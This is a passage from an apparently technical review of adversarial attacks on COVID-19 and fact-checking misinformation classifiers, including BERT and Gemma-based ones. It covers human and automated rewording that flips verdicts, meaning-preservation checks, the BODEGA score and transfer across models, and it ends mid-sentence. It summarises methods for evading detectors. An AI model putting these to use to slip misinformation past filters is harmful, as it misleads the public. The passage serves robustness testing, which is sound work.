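Both halves of the edit could have helped. "Cure" is first in Koloski and colleagues' list of words that stand out in the false posts, and players had learned to use the name "covid19". To separate the two effects, a tester would also submit "Cure for #covid19" and "Treatment for Corona Virus", with the same punctuation throughout. The effects are independent if each half adds roughly the same amount to s with and without the other, but in a transformer they may not be.

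The change of meaning is more serious, because a cure ends the disease but a treatment may only relieve or shorten it. Hospitals were already using treatments for COVID-19 in 2020, so "there is a treatment for covid19" was true while "there is a cure for coronavirus" was false.

The published pair must be an excerpt, because the game excluded tweets shorter than 90 characters, and the rest of the tweet could make the edit valid. If the full tweet recommended garlic, for example, evidence that garlic has no effect on the disease would refute both versions, but evidence that it shortened the illness by a day would refute only the version that says "cure". Cegin and colleagues accepted the edit, but a stricter judge could reasonably reject it.

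They also explain the game with an invented example. The original tweet says that the moon landing "newer happened" and was "a fake endeavour by the US" to hide a takeover by reptilians. The rewritten version says that the "lunar landing didn't happen" and calls it a "complete cover up story". They give no score for either version.

This rewrite preserves the original meaning better than the cure example does. Both versions deny the landing, blame the United States and give the same motive, so one fact-check would cover both. A careful reader might notice that "fake endeavour" suggests a staged event, while a "cover up story" could be just a story. The rewrite also removes the misspelling "newer", and that change might itself affect the score.

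#### Small words with large effects

Phrase edits can add or remove words that matter to a reader but that the classifier ignores. Patwa and colleagues removed English stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") before training their baseline. Standard stop-word lists include "not", so a classifier that uses one gives "masks are effective" and "masks are not effective" the same score.

Flores and Hao tested a milder deletion, removing words such as "absolutely" and "completely" from false statements. This changed none of the labels from the classifier trained on politicians' statements and 0.9% of the labels from the one trained on election news. The average probability of "fake" rose by 2.7 points for the first classifier and fell by 0.8 points for the second. A classifier that passes this test might still react to other phrase edits, because these adverbs are only a small group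 of words.

Flores and Hao assume that removing words like "completely" leaves the meaning intact, which is usually true for a sentence like "the banks are completely insolvent". But "masks are not completely effective" is true, and deleting "completely" gives "masks are not effective", which is false. An editor who deletes a word should check whether the deletion changes the effect of a "not", "only" or "if" elsewhere in the sentence.

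Words that attribute a claim to someone need the same care. "A video says garlic cures covid" can be true even though garlic does not cure COVID-19. Deleting "a video says" turns a report of the claim into the claim itself. This matters in the game's dataset because many of its false posts come from fact-checking sites, which often describe a claim instead of repeating it. *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System* found that "Facebook post" appears mainly in false texts. Replacing it with "someone wrote" might raise the score, but the edit would hide the fact-checker's wording rather than that of the person who made the false claim.

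#### How much phrase edits affect classifiers

An editor probably has fewer ways to reword misinformation about specific facts without changing its meaning than to reword propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues sorted by hand 20 automated edits for propaganda detection and 20 for fact-checking. Of the propaganda edits, 10 kept exactly the same meaning and none changed it greatly. Replacing "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage was enough to change the label. Of the fact-checking edits, only 2 kept exactly the same meaning and 5 changed it greatly, often by altering a name or a number.

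Automated attacks that replace one word at a time miss many of the phrase edits that people make. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, had a language model reword each text and then split the result into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in" and "is resulting in" to "has caused". Their program tried these changes alone and in combination. With at most 50 queries per text, it flipped 44.4% of the verdicts of a BERT fact-checking classifier, compared with 30.9% for BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words. For propaganda, the figures were 38.7% and 34.6%. The two programs also search differently, so the longer replacements may not explain the whole gap.

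The program discards changes that only add or delete words. Often the language model has moved a phrase within the sentence, and applying only half of the move would lose or repeat information. People who write the whole sentence themselves avoid this problem, but it can arise if a tester later splits their edits into separate changes. If someone changes "In May, the government closed schools" to "The government closed schools in May", undoing only the deletion would give the date twice.

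Phrase edits can also change the tone of a text. In the same experiments, asking the language model for informal wording scored best on news articles, sentences from news, and encyclopaedia text, while formal wording scored best on Twitter threads. The differences were modest, and the score combined flips with similarity to the original. When Wan and colleagues repeated their reversal experiment with tone instead of word choice, they found a much larger effect, with the BERT classifier's average accuracy falling to 8.8%. A tester should record whether a phrase edit makes a text more or less formal, since a change of tone may explain a flip better than any single word.

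#### Why phrases take the most judging

A judge can check a name against a reference source and a unit conversion with a calculator. Reworded phrases are harder to check, because no list could cover every rewording and the new wording may change several parts of a claim at once: its strength, its certainty, whom it covers or what caused what. For example, "linked to" is weaker than "caused by", and "patients recovered" may mean some patients or all of them.

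Przybyła, McGill and Saggion accept changing "verified facts" to "confirmed data" as keeping the meaning. That seems right for most sentences, though facts about what a politician said are not usually data. They contrast it with a BERT-ATTACK edit that replaced "Guardian" with "forward", which removed a newspaper's name and left the sentence ungrammatical. They also found that language models tend to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which can weaken an accusation so much that it becomes a different claim.

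The judge can check whether an edit keeps the meaning by asking whether either version could be true while the other is false. Replacing "moon landing" with "lunar landing" passes this test, but replacing "cure" with "treatment" fails because a treatment can work without curing anyone. The judge should check both directions, since every cure is a treatment and checking only from "cure" to "treatment" would let the edit through.

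## Checking that the meaning survived

A strict test of whether an edit preserved meaning is to ask if one version could be true while the other is false. Many published studies use looser tests. An edit can pass one test and fail another, so two flip rates are comparable only if the researchers judged meaning the same way.

### Three standards

The strict standard requires the edited text to make the same claim as the original. A second requires only that the same fact-check still applies, and a third only that a reader would still give the text the same label.

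Suppose a false post reads "a Harvard study shows that masks damage the lungs", and an editor changes "Harvard" to "Oxford". This changes the claim, because a Harvard study could exist without an Oxford one. If neither university published such a study, both posts are false and the label stays the same. Whether the fact-check still applies depends on how it refuted the original. An article explaining that masks don't damage the lungs applies to both versions, but one that only reports Harvard's denial doesn't refute the Oxford version.

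Magomere and colleagues count this edit as retaining the meaning. They asked raters whether the fact-check helps verify the edited claim and whether the edit conveys the same main claim. Raters must judge what counts as "main", and they can treat the lungs as the main claim and the university as a detail. This standard suits claim matching, where a person reads the fact-check and can see that it names another university.

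| Edit to a false claim | Same label? | Same fact-check? | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48 hours" to "2 days" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "48 hours" to "3 days" | Probably | In part | No |
| "A Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" | Probably | Depends on the fact-check | No |
| Adding "It is not true that" | No | Yes | No |

The fact-check standard isn't enough for testing a classifier, because the same article covers both the original claim and the negated one, even though their correct labels differ.

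There is a reasonable case for the label standard, since people who repost a false claim do change such details, and the operator of a filter wants to catch the post whichever university it names. But the Oxford version makes a new claim, so someone has to fact-check it to establish its label. When an edit keeps the same claim, the original fact-check still applies. A tester should therefore use the strict standard for the main flip rate, and report edits like the Oxford one separately after checking the new claims.

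### Flips that kept the sentiment

Mozes and colleagues measured how many flips still counted after independent raters judged the sentiment of the texts. They used the 170 film reviews from their strict task, in which crowdworkers replaced single words and had to preserve the meaning. The classifier was a RoBERTa model that labelled 93.8% of unedited test reviews correctly. A separate group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with an average of between three and four ratings per text. The researchers counted the sentiment as preserved if the average rating was on the same side of 3 as the review's original label, and left out texts that averaged exactly 3.

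They put four automated attacks through the same check. The last column multiplies the other two, so it is approximate:

| Who or what made the edits | Reviews flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Valid flips among all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

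People did better than two of the programs on flips overall but came last on valid flips. Their flipped reviews moved an average of 1.15 points from the originals on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the programs.

Rating noise explains only part of this, because the same procedure gave much higher figures for the programs, and 90% for the reviews that people edited without flipping the verdict. So 42% of the flipped reviews had changed sentiment, against 10% of the others. A fairly accurate classifier should produce this gap, because its label should change when an edit turns a negative review into a positive one. Bad edits are therefore more common among flips than among edits overall, and a tester who checks a random sample of all edits will underestimate how many flips are bad.

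Editing by hand does take fewer queries. People needed an average of 10.9 for a flip that kept the sentiment, while TextFooler needed about 515 and SememePSO about 141,000. The figure for people leaves out the queries that the software made to highlight influential words. Programs can try hundreds of near-synonyms until one works. A person who has tried ten may be more tempted to choose a word that changes the tone, though the study did not test this explanation.

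Keeping the sentiment is also a much weaker requirement than keeping the claim. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. The raters still gave the review 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. The edit passes the sentiment check even though it reverses the sentence's claim. TextFooler's 93% would probably have been much lower if the raters had compared individual claims. A short tweet has no other sentences to preserve its message after such an edit.

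### Why the game found so few failures

Cegin and colleagues rejected 2 of the 130 texts from their game (1.5%), while 42% of the human flips in the film-review study failed. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Cegin and colleagues checked the texts themselves, knowing what the players were trying to do, while Mozes and colleagues had independent raters check theirs. Researchers who have watched a game may read an edit the way the player meant it. For example, Cegin and colleagues accepted "treatment" as a replacement for "cure", which many independent raters would probably reject.

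The tasks also differ in how hard it is to flip the classifier's output without changing the meaning. The words that determine how a review is classified are often the ones that express its opinion, so an editor who replaces "dullest" has few options that preserve the meaning. In the game, words such as "coronavirus" strongly affected the classifier's output, and players could replace them without changing the claim. The game's classifier was also a word-count model, which was probably easier to flip with trivial changes than RoBERTa. Players could also add and delete words, which made it easier to repair a sentence after a replacement.

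The participants also differed. The game's 17 players knew something about false information detection and could skip a tweet. The crowdworkers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review, and the job took far longer than planned, so some may have stopped caring about the rules.

No one has separated these causes. The players probably preserved the meaning more often than the crowdworkers, but independent raters would probably reject more than two of their texts. If raters rejected a tenth of the game's 80 successes, the players' success rate would fall from 64% to 58%, and if they rejected 42%, it would fall to 37%.

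### When an automatic score replaces readers

Many researchers avoid the cost of human raters by calculating how similar two texts are. Przybyła and colleagues introduced one such measure in their 2023 study, the BODEGA score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it does not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

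1 - (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The score for an attack is the average over all the texts it tried to edit, including those it failed to flip.

#### What the raters found

A 2024 competition tested this score against human judgement (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Six teams wrote programs to attack misinformation classifiers, with three classifiers for each of five problems: biased news, propaganda, fact-checking, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The automatic ranking used each team's average BODEGA score over these 15 combinations.

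For the human evaluation, the organisers drew 100 successful flips at random from each team, giving 600 pairs of original and edited texts. These came from the fact-checking problem and a classifier already trained on adversarial examples. One participant and one organiser rated each pair, with the differences highlighted. They judged whether the edit preserved the meaning, changed it, or made no sense, and recorded their confidence from 1 to 5. A third person settled disagreements, and if all three answers differed, the answer given with the most confidence counted.

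The table combines the human ratings with the automatic scores for the same problem and classifier. The last column is the share of texts flipped multiplied by the share of flips that kept the meaning.

| Team | Automatic rank overall | BODEGA score | Texts flipped | Semantic similarity | Meaning kept | Valid flips among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 1 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
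| TextTrojaners | 2 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 3 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 4 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 5 | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 6 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The two leading teams produced the fewest valid flips, but semantic similarity scores barely reflected this. SINAI's average score was only 0.05 higher than TextTrojaners', although raters accepted 99% of SINAI's edits and 7% of TextTrojaners'. TurQUaz scored lower on semantic similarity than both leaders, yet raters judged its edits far more favorably.

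The results differ partly because the teams made different kinds of changes. SINAI replaced letters with look-alike characters, so readers saw almost the same text. MMU_NLP partly did the same, and TurQUaz also split words with spaces. Their results provide little evidence about replacing whole words. OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri replaced words, and raters accepted only 7% to 14% of their edits.

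Fazla and colleagues, who competed as TextTrojaners, report that raters judged 63% of their examples to have changed meaning and another 30% to make no sense. Their program used a language model to find replacement words that fit the sentence, but didn't require them to mean the same as the originals, so it could choose an antonym. It could also delete words, which the team suspects caused many of the nonsensical sentences.

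These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 study by Przybyła and colleagues, in which 82.5% of hand-sorted machine edits passed. Those edits were the ones with the highest BODEGA scores, and they passed if the original label still applied. In the competition, raters saw randomly chosen flips and accepted an edit only if the meaning was essentially unchanged. The attacking programs also differed, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the gap comes from the different standards.

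The raters often disagreed. Their initial agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which is moderate on the scale in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well language models agree with human judges. Raters eventually accepted about 48% of the 600 pairs. If the kappa was calculated over all the pairs together, and 5% to 20% of them made no sense, the first two raters gave the same answer about 70% to 74% of the time. One person's verdict on a single edit is therefore too unreliable to use alone, but this much disagreement can't explain a gap between 7% and 99%.

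#### Why a wrong date scores well

The phrase "milk sweets older then 48 hours" has 31 characters, and changing "48 hours" to "2 days" takes 6 single-character edits. Its character similarity is therefore 1 - 6/31, or 0.81. Przybyła and colleagues mention a change from 1990 to 1991 as the kind of small replacement that can alter a claim. In an invented sentence of the same length, it scores much better:

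| Original | Change | Edit distance | Character similarity | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk sweets older then 48 hours | "48 hours" to "2 days" | 6 | 0.81 | Yes |
| milk sweets older then 48 hours | "48 hours" to "3 days" | 6 | 0.81 | No |
| The first case appeared in 1990 | "1990" to "1991" | 1 | 0.97 | No |

If the first and last edits both flip the label, the wrong date gets the higher BODEGA score unless its semantic similarity is less than five-sixths of the other edit's. BLEURT can detect some small changes that matter because its training covered contradictions, but the competition's results suggest that it misses many changed names and dates.

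Averaging may also hide errors. The program matches up the sentences of the two texts and averages their semantic similarity, so one altered sentence has little effect on a long article's score. In the fact-checking data, each text consists of a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia, which the program compares separately. If an attack changes only the claim, the unchanged evidence still adds a near-perfect score to the average.

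Length affects character similarity in the same way. In a 200-character tweet, the conversion to days would score 0.97 and the wrong date 0.995, so the measure hardly distinguishes between small edits. A tester can still use the BODEGA score to discard texts that a program has made unrecognizable, but not to decide which flips are valid.

### Whether the text looks natural

An edit can preserve the claim and still produce a sentence that no one would write. This matters if the test is meant to represent how people reword false claims. Przybyła and colleagues add that readers may ignore a message that looks artificial or distorted. Their competition did not measure this.

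In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked crowdworkers to rate sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Each person saw only one version of a sentence. Unedited sentences averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42, a small difference. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 27% of the total for edited sentences and 17% for unedited ones.

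How often people suspect that a text was edited depends heavily on the form of the question. In a 2023 survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, cited by Tonni and colleagues, people who had to choose between "human" and "computer altered" suspected 60% of the edited texts and 21% of the originals. People who can answer "probably human" may choose that for texts they slightly doubt. Expectations also matter, since the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60 when Tonni and colleagues told a smaller group that most of the sentences were altered, although the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. A figure for suspicion is therefore meaningful only when compared with the figure for unedited texts from the same session.

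In the study by Tonni and colleagues, sentences with typing errors seemed more suspicious on average than those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms (2.55 against 2.24). This may be because the typing-error program could alter up to half the words in a sentence, and several typos in a row look more deliberate or mechanical than a single slip. A single typo can still look more natural than a clumsy synonym. In one example, "american teen comedies" becomes "usa childish comedies", while the typing-error program only changes "graced" to "gaced".

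Mozes and colleagues also found that the more words a person or program had replaced, the less natural the review seemed, though the correlation was modest (-0.31). Among edits that flipped the classifier's verdict and kept the sentiment, people's were not significantly more or less natural than the programs'. People made fewer grammatical errors than some of the programs. Their edited reviews contained more errors than the original 35% of the time, compared with 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

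Similarity measures can't replace these ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared their readers' suspicion with eleven such measures, including BLEURT, and found correlations between -0.14 and 0.02. Individual readers are not very reliable either. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score for only 43. Because readers disagree so much, their ratings are useful only when averaged over many texts.

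### A rating procedure

Raters should be people who neither wrote the edits nor know which ones changed the classifier's verdict. At least two raters should separately compare each edited text with its original. They should see the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted, because a changed digit is easy to overlook. They also need time to look up names and convert units.

The question can be whether one text could be true while the other is false, with three possible answers:

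- **Same claim:** neither text could be true without the other.
- **Different claim:** one could be true while the other is false.
- **No sense:** the edited text has no clear meaning.

The competition's instructions listed changed names, years and places as examples of a changed meaning. Taken literally, they would rule out replacing "coronavirus" with "covid19". A better instruction for raters is that a new name is acceptable if it refers to the same thing in that sentence.

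Some pairs should be controls with known answers. To check their language-model rewrites, Wan and colleagues mixed 100 rewritten pairs with 100 pairs of unrelated texts. Three experts judged whether the two texts in each pair described the same fact, and got 94%, 87% and 92.5% right. Almost anyone can recognise an unrelated pair, so these scores are less reassuring than they seem. If the experts got all the unrelated pairs right, they rejected 12, 26 and 15 of the 100 rewrites. Harder controls, such as "48 hours" changed to "3 days" or a date moved by a year, would show whether raters notice the errors that matter.

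#### Settling disagreements

If two raters disagree, a third can decide. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three unless all three answers differ. In that case, the safest choice is to count the edit as invalid, because the tester has to show that the classifier made a mistake. The competition's rule of taking the most confident answer could let one overconfident rater outweigh two who doubt that the meaning survived.

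Magomere and colleagues use a stricter rule and accept an edit only if all three raters do. Suppose each rater accepts 90% of good edits and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. The two rules then accept:

| Rule | Good edits accepted | Bad edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 1% |

A majority vote is better for estimating a flip rate, because requiring unanimity would discard more than a quarter of the valid flips. Unanimity is better when choosing examples to publish or to train a classifier on, since including a bad edit can do more harm than leaving out a good one.

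The tester should then report the raw flip rate, the share of all texts with a valid flip, and the raters' agreement before anyone settled their differences.

#### Rating naturalness separately

A different group should rate naturalness, as in the film-review study, where no one rated both qualities. They should see one text at a time, without the original or any highlighting, and the set should include the unedited texts. False tweets often contain errors already (the one about milk sweets has "older then" for "older than"), so the useful figure is the difference in rating between the edited and unedited versions. An edit that preserves the claim but reads oddly can stay in the test, with its low rating reported.

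The competition's organisers allowed about an hour for 100 pairs. At that rate, one person could check the meaning of the game's 125 texts in about 75 minutes.

### What a language-model judge can do

Cegin and colleagues call their manual check a bottleneck and suggest automating it. A language model is now the obvious candidate. Magomere and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write edits and to check them. To test the checker, three of the researchers rated 60 edits (20 with typos, 20 with replaced names and 20 in dialect). GPT-4o had accepted half of each group and rejected the rest.

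The researchers judged every edit that the model accepted in this sample to be valid, so its precision was 100%. Its recall, the share of all valid edits that it accepted, was 55.67%. The published figures for each group imply that the researchers found 54 valid edits, so 24 of the 30 edits that the model rejected were valid.

The recall figure depends on the equal split between accepted and rejected edits. If a model accepts 80 of 100 edits, and four-fifths of the 20 it rejects are also good, its recall is 83%. The perfect precision is also uncertain, because a checker that is wrong about one acceptance in ten would still get 30 right in a row about 4% of the time. The precision also reflects the looser standard, since the raters accepted 17 of the 20 edits with replaced names and might have accepted fewer if they had asked whether the claim was strictly the same.

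An automatic judge's high agreement with people can be misleading when nearly all the edits keep their meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes in wording affect language models, experts and a language-model judge agreed on 94% of ratings of whether edited test questions kept their meaning. But the judge found only five failures among 2,400 edited questions. A program that always answered "same meaning" would have agreed with the judge in all but five cases, yet it would have found no bad edits. The study's results for paraphrases are more informative. GPT-4o rated these on a five-point scale, and its agreement with the experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.678, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

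A judge can also pass an edit because almost nothing changed. Tran therefore reports edit distance next to the judge's verdicts, and treats "same meaning" as good evidence only if the wording changed noticeably. In the BODEGA score, by contrast, a larger edit distance lowers the score. Tran also tried the similarity of the texts' vectors, but it added little because it rose and fell with the judge's verdicts. The judge in that study, Llama-3.3-70B, was a stronger model than the one that wrote the edits. Using a separate model is a sensible precaution, because a model that misreads a text when paraphrasing it may make the same mistake when checking the paraphrase.

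These judges are all older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. A tester can find out by giving a model the same controls as the human raters, including many wrong dates and faulty conversions. To interpret the result, *Judge's Verdict* compares the kappa between a model and people with the kappa between people, which averaged 0.801 on its own data. If the model passes, it can sort the edits first. People would then check everything it rejects and a sample of what it accepts, spending more of their time on the flips, where changed claims are most likely.

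## Repeating the test on other classifiers

An edit that flips one classifier's label may not flip another's, even if both were trained on the same posts. A tester can measure how well the edited texts transfer by submitting them to a second classifier without further changes and counting the flips. The tester can also have people make new edits while seeing the second classifier's scores, which shows whether they can flip its labels too, perhaps with different words.

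Cegin and colleagues published results only for the second approach. They asked one of the game's best players, who knew their findings about the seven kinds of edit, to play again with the same tweets and interface. This expert played against DistilBERT and then against an LSTM, both trained on the same COVID-19 posts as the original word-count model.

| | Word-count model | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
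| Players | 17 people | The expert | The expert |
| Challenges won | 80 of 125 (64%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Edits of the seven kinds per success (calculated) | 3.8 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| The expert's average tries | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| The expert's average time | 3 min 4 s | 3 min 55 s | 1 min 25 s |

The expert lost the first seven challenges against DistilBERT and then won 18 in a row. The losses to the LSTM also came near the beginning. (The expert's average time of 3 minutes 4 seconds on the word-count model is identical to the doubtful average that the study gives for all failed challenges in the original game, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

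These results show that someone who knows the seven kinds of edit can flip a transformer's verdicts, but not that knowing them helped, because nobody played without that knowledge and "phrases" covers almost any rewording. A good control would be an equally experienced player who had not seen the analysis. Cegin and colleagues also don't report checking whether the expert's texts kept their meaning. Each success against DistilBERT took more than twice as many edits as in the original game, so the claims had more chances to change in meaning.

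### Tiny changes followed by a jump

DistilBERT gave the tweets an average starting confidence of 0.096%, compared with 6.35% for the word-count model. Most of the expert's edits changed DistilBERT's confidence by less than 0.001%, but the last edit often raised it by more than 70%. The expert found this confusing at first and skipped some challenges, but later used the tiny changes as a guide.

The percentage scale can produce a pattern like this. Suppose four edits each add 2 to the score s, which starts at -7:

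| | s | Confidence in "real" | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -7 | 0.09% | |
| After edit 1 | -5 | 0.67% | 0.6 |
| After edit 2 | -3 | 4.7% | 4.1 |
| After edit 3 | -1 | 26.9% | 22.2 |
| After edit 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 46.2 |

All four edits contribute equally, but the last one moves the confidence 80 times as far as the first.

The pattern the expert saw is too extreme for equal steps to explain. At a confidence of 0.096%, a rise of 0.001 percentage points means that s has increased by only about 0.01. A jump of more than 70 points requires an increase of at least 3.5, wherever it starts. Some tweets may have started far below the average, for instance at 0.001%, where an edit that added 0.5 to s would raise the confidence by less than 0.001 points. Even then, the last edit must have increased s by much more than 0.5.

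One possible reason is that edits interact in a transformer, so the last edit may have worked only because of the earlier ones. The game's rules also contribute, because a challenge ends when the confidence reaches the target, so the last edit is always the one that crossed it. A tester can investigate by making only the last edit to the original tweet, then undoing the earlier edits one at a time in the final version. If the label stays flipped without some of them, the tester can leave those out and have fewer edits to check for changes of meaning.

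Showing s in the interface also matters. If the game had rounded scores to whole percentages, the expert would have seen 0% after most edits and couldn't have told which ones helped. A starting confidence near zero is also poor evidence that a classifier will resist edits, since the expert won 18 times in a row despite it.

### Which edits the expert used

The table gives the number of edits per successful text, with each kind's share of the total in brackets. The shares come from the published counts.

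| Edit kind | Word-count model | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.96 (25%) | 2.22 (26%) | 1.83 (34%) |
| Phrases | 0.73 (19%) | 2.50 (29%) | 1.30 (24%) |
| Abbreviations | 0.73 (19%) | 1.28 (15%) | 0.74 (14%) |
| Tense | 0.41 (11%) | 1.00 (12%) | 0.48 (9%) |
| Spelling | 0.46 (12%) | 0.56 (6%) | 0.30 (6%) |
| Singular/plural | 0.30 (8%) | 0.56 (6%) | 0.26 (5%) |
| Units | 0.24 (6%) | 0.50 (6%) | 0.48 (9%) |

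Cegin and colleagues note that the shares of spelling, abbreviation and singular/plural edits fell on both new models. However, the expert made more spelling edits per success against DistilBERT than the original players had made against the word-count model, even though DistilBERT's pretraining should make it less sensitive to word forms. The share of spelling edits fell because the number of phrase edits more than tripled.

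The differences in the mix could also be due to chance. Chi-squared tests comparing each new model's counts with the original ones give p-values of about 0.16 for DistilBERT and 0.09 for the LSTM, and these tests wrongly treat every edit as independent. The expert's personal habits could also explain the differences, because the first column covers everyone who succeeded in the original game, and the expert's own mix of edits in that game is unpublished. Cegin and colleagues say that no clear conclusion follows from the comparison.

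### How uncertain the success rates are

With only 25 challenges, luck could move the success rate a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for a proportion p out of n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It works better than the simplest textbook formula when n is small or p is near 0 or 1.

| Classifier | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
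|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 80 of 125 (64%) | 55% to 72% |
| DistilBERT | 18 of 25 (72%) | 52% to 86% |
| LSTM | 23 of 29 (79%) | 62% to 90% |

The intervals overlap so much that the game gives no good evidence that any of the three classifiers is easier to flip than the others.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes independent trials with the same chance of success. The expert's results break this assumption. All 7 losses came before the 18 wins, which would have a 1 in 480,700 chance of happening if the order were random. The expert was learning, so the 72% success rate depends on when the session ended. Another 25 wins would have raised it to 86%.

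Repeated players and tweets also add to the uncertainty. Survey researchers often allow for such clustering by dividing n by 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. The original game had about 7.4 challenges per player. If r were 0.2, an invented value, its 125 challenges would be equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 51% to 75%. Allowing for repeated tweets could widen it further. No such correction can show how other people would do against DistilBERT, because only one person played against it.

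Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, faced a similar problem when they tested each article in four rewritten versions. They sensibly calculated a separate Wilson interval for each version, with the number of articles as n. Pooling the versions would have made 90 articles look like 360 independent tests.

The expert played the LSTM game last, after practising on two other classifiers, and Cegin and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the better results. Repeating the tweets also helps the player, who has already thought of several ways to reword them, although Cegin and colleagues considered the repetition harmless because old tricks might not work on a new model. They don't publish the LSTM's starting confidence either, so its tweets may have started closer to the target. A better test would use several players, vary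 the order of the classifiers and give each player new tweets for each classifier.

### Submitting the same texts to another model

Cegin and colleagues say they compared the original edited texts against the two new models, but they don't publish how many of the texts changed the models' verdicts. Sending the 80 successful texts to both models takes only 160 queries, plus the queries for the unedited tweets. The tester should leave out any tweet that the new classifier already labels "real" before editing, and any edit that changed the claim.

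The 45 texts that failed in the original game would make a useful control group. If 40% of the successful texts flip DistilBERT's label and 35% of the failed ones do too, then nearly any rewording works about as well as the successful ones, and the weaknesses players found in the first model explain few of the flips.

Tests on other subjects show that transfer can be high. In *SemAttack* (2022), an automated attack edited Yelp reviews to fool an LSTM, and up to 81.2% of attempts to fool BERT with such texts succeeded. Texts made against the model that was harder to fool transferred better, which is a reason to collect edits against a classifier that is hard to fool. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found, on film reviews and news topics, that examples made against several models together transfer better than examples made against one. A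 game could use this by showing players the lowest confidence from several classifiers, so that a text succeeds only if it flips every classifier's verdict.

Neither study tested misinformation classifiers. Edits that fool one classifier of COVID-19 tweets could often fool another if both learned the same links from the same posts, such as the link between "covid19" and genuine news. The edits would probably work less often on a classifier trained on different data.

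### Whether larger models resist better

Automated attacks allow comparisons across more models than one person can test by hand. Przybyła and colleagues trained an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, as classifiers and ran eight attacks against them. The Gemma versions had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the results below, each attack started from non-credible texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, as the game did. The table gives the best attack's BODEGA score, which combines flips with similarity to the original, so a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

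| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The LSTM, by far the smallest model, was the most vulnerable on every task. The Gemma models were more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks, although they were generally more accurate on unedited texts. The largest gap was in fact-checking, where the score against Gemma 7B was 27% higher than against BERT. On biased news, however, Gemma 7B was much harder to attack than the other models.

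The pattern was weaker when the attacks could start from any text and change its label in either direction. Gemma 7B then scored lower than BERT on biased news and propaganda, and only slightly higher on the other two tasks. The results don't support a general rule that larger models are easier to fool, but they show that a more accurate classifier can be more vulnerable.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion tested TREPAT, their attack with a language model's rewordings and a limit of 50 queries per text, on the same four types of classifier. The version that applies small changes one after another flipped these shares of the labels:

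| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 20.8% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Propaganda | 54.6% | 38.7% | 49.3% | 39.2% |
| Fact-checking | 57.5% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Rumours | 21.4% | 14.2% | 17.8% | 18.3% |

The LSTM is again the most vulnerable classifier in every task, but in fact-checking BERT is now more vulnerable than either Gemma model. A simpler version of TREPAT, which submits the language model's rewordings whole, also flipped BERT's fact-checking labels more often than Gemma 7B's (64.4% against 54.8%). A tester choosing between BERT and Gemma 7B could reach opposite conclusions with different attacks. One of the versions of TREPAT had the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier, so its results are a reasonable guide to what an attack can do with few queries.

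With enough queries, nearly every classifier fails. Fazla and colleagues extended BeamAttack, which keeps several partly edited versions of a text and develops the most promising ones. On COVID-19 misinformation, it flipped 98% to 100% of the labels of all three classifiers they tested:

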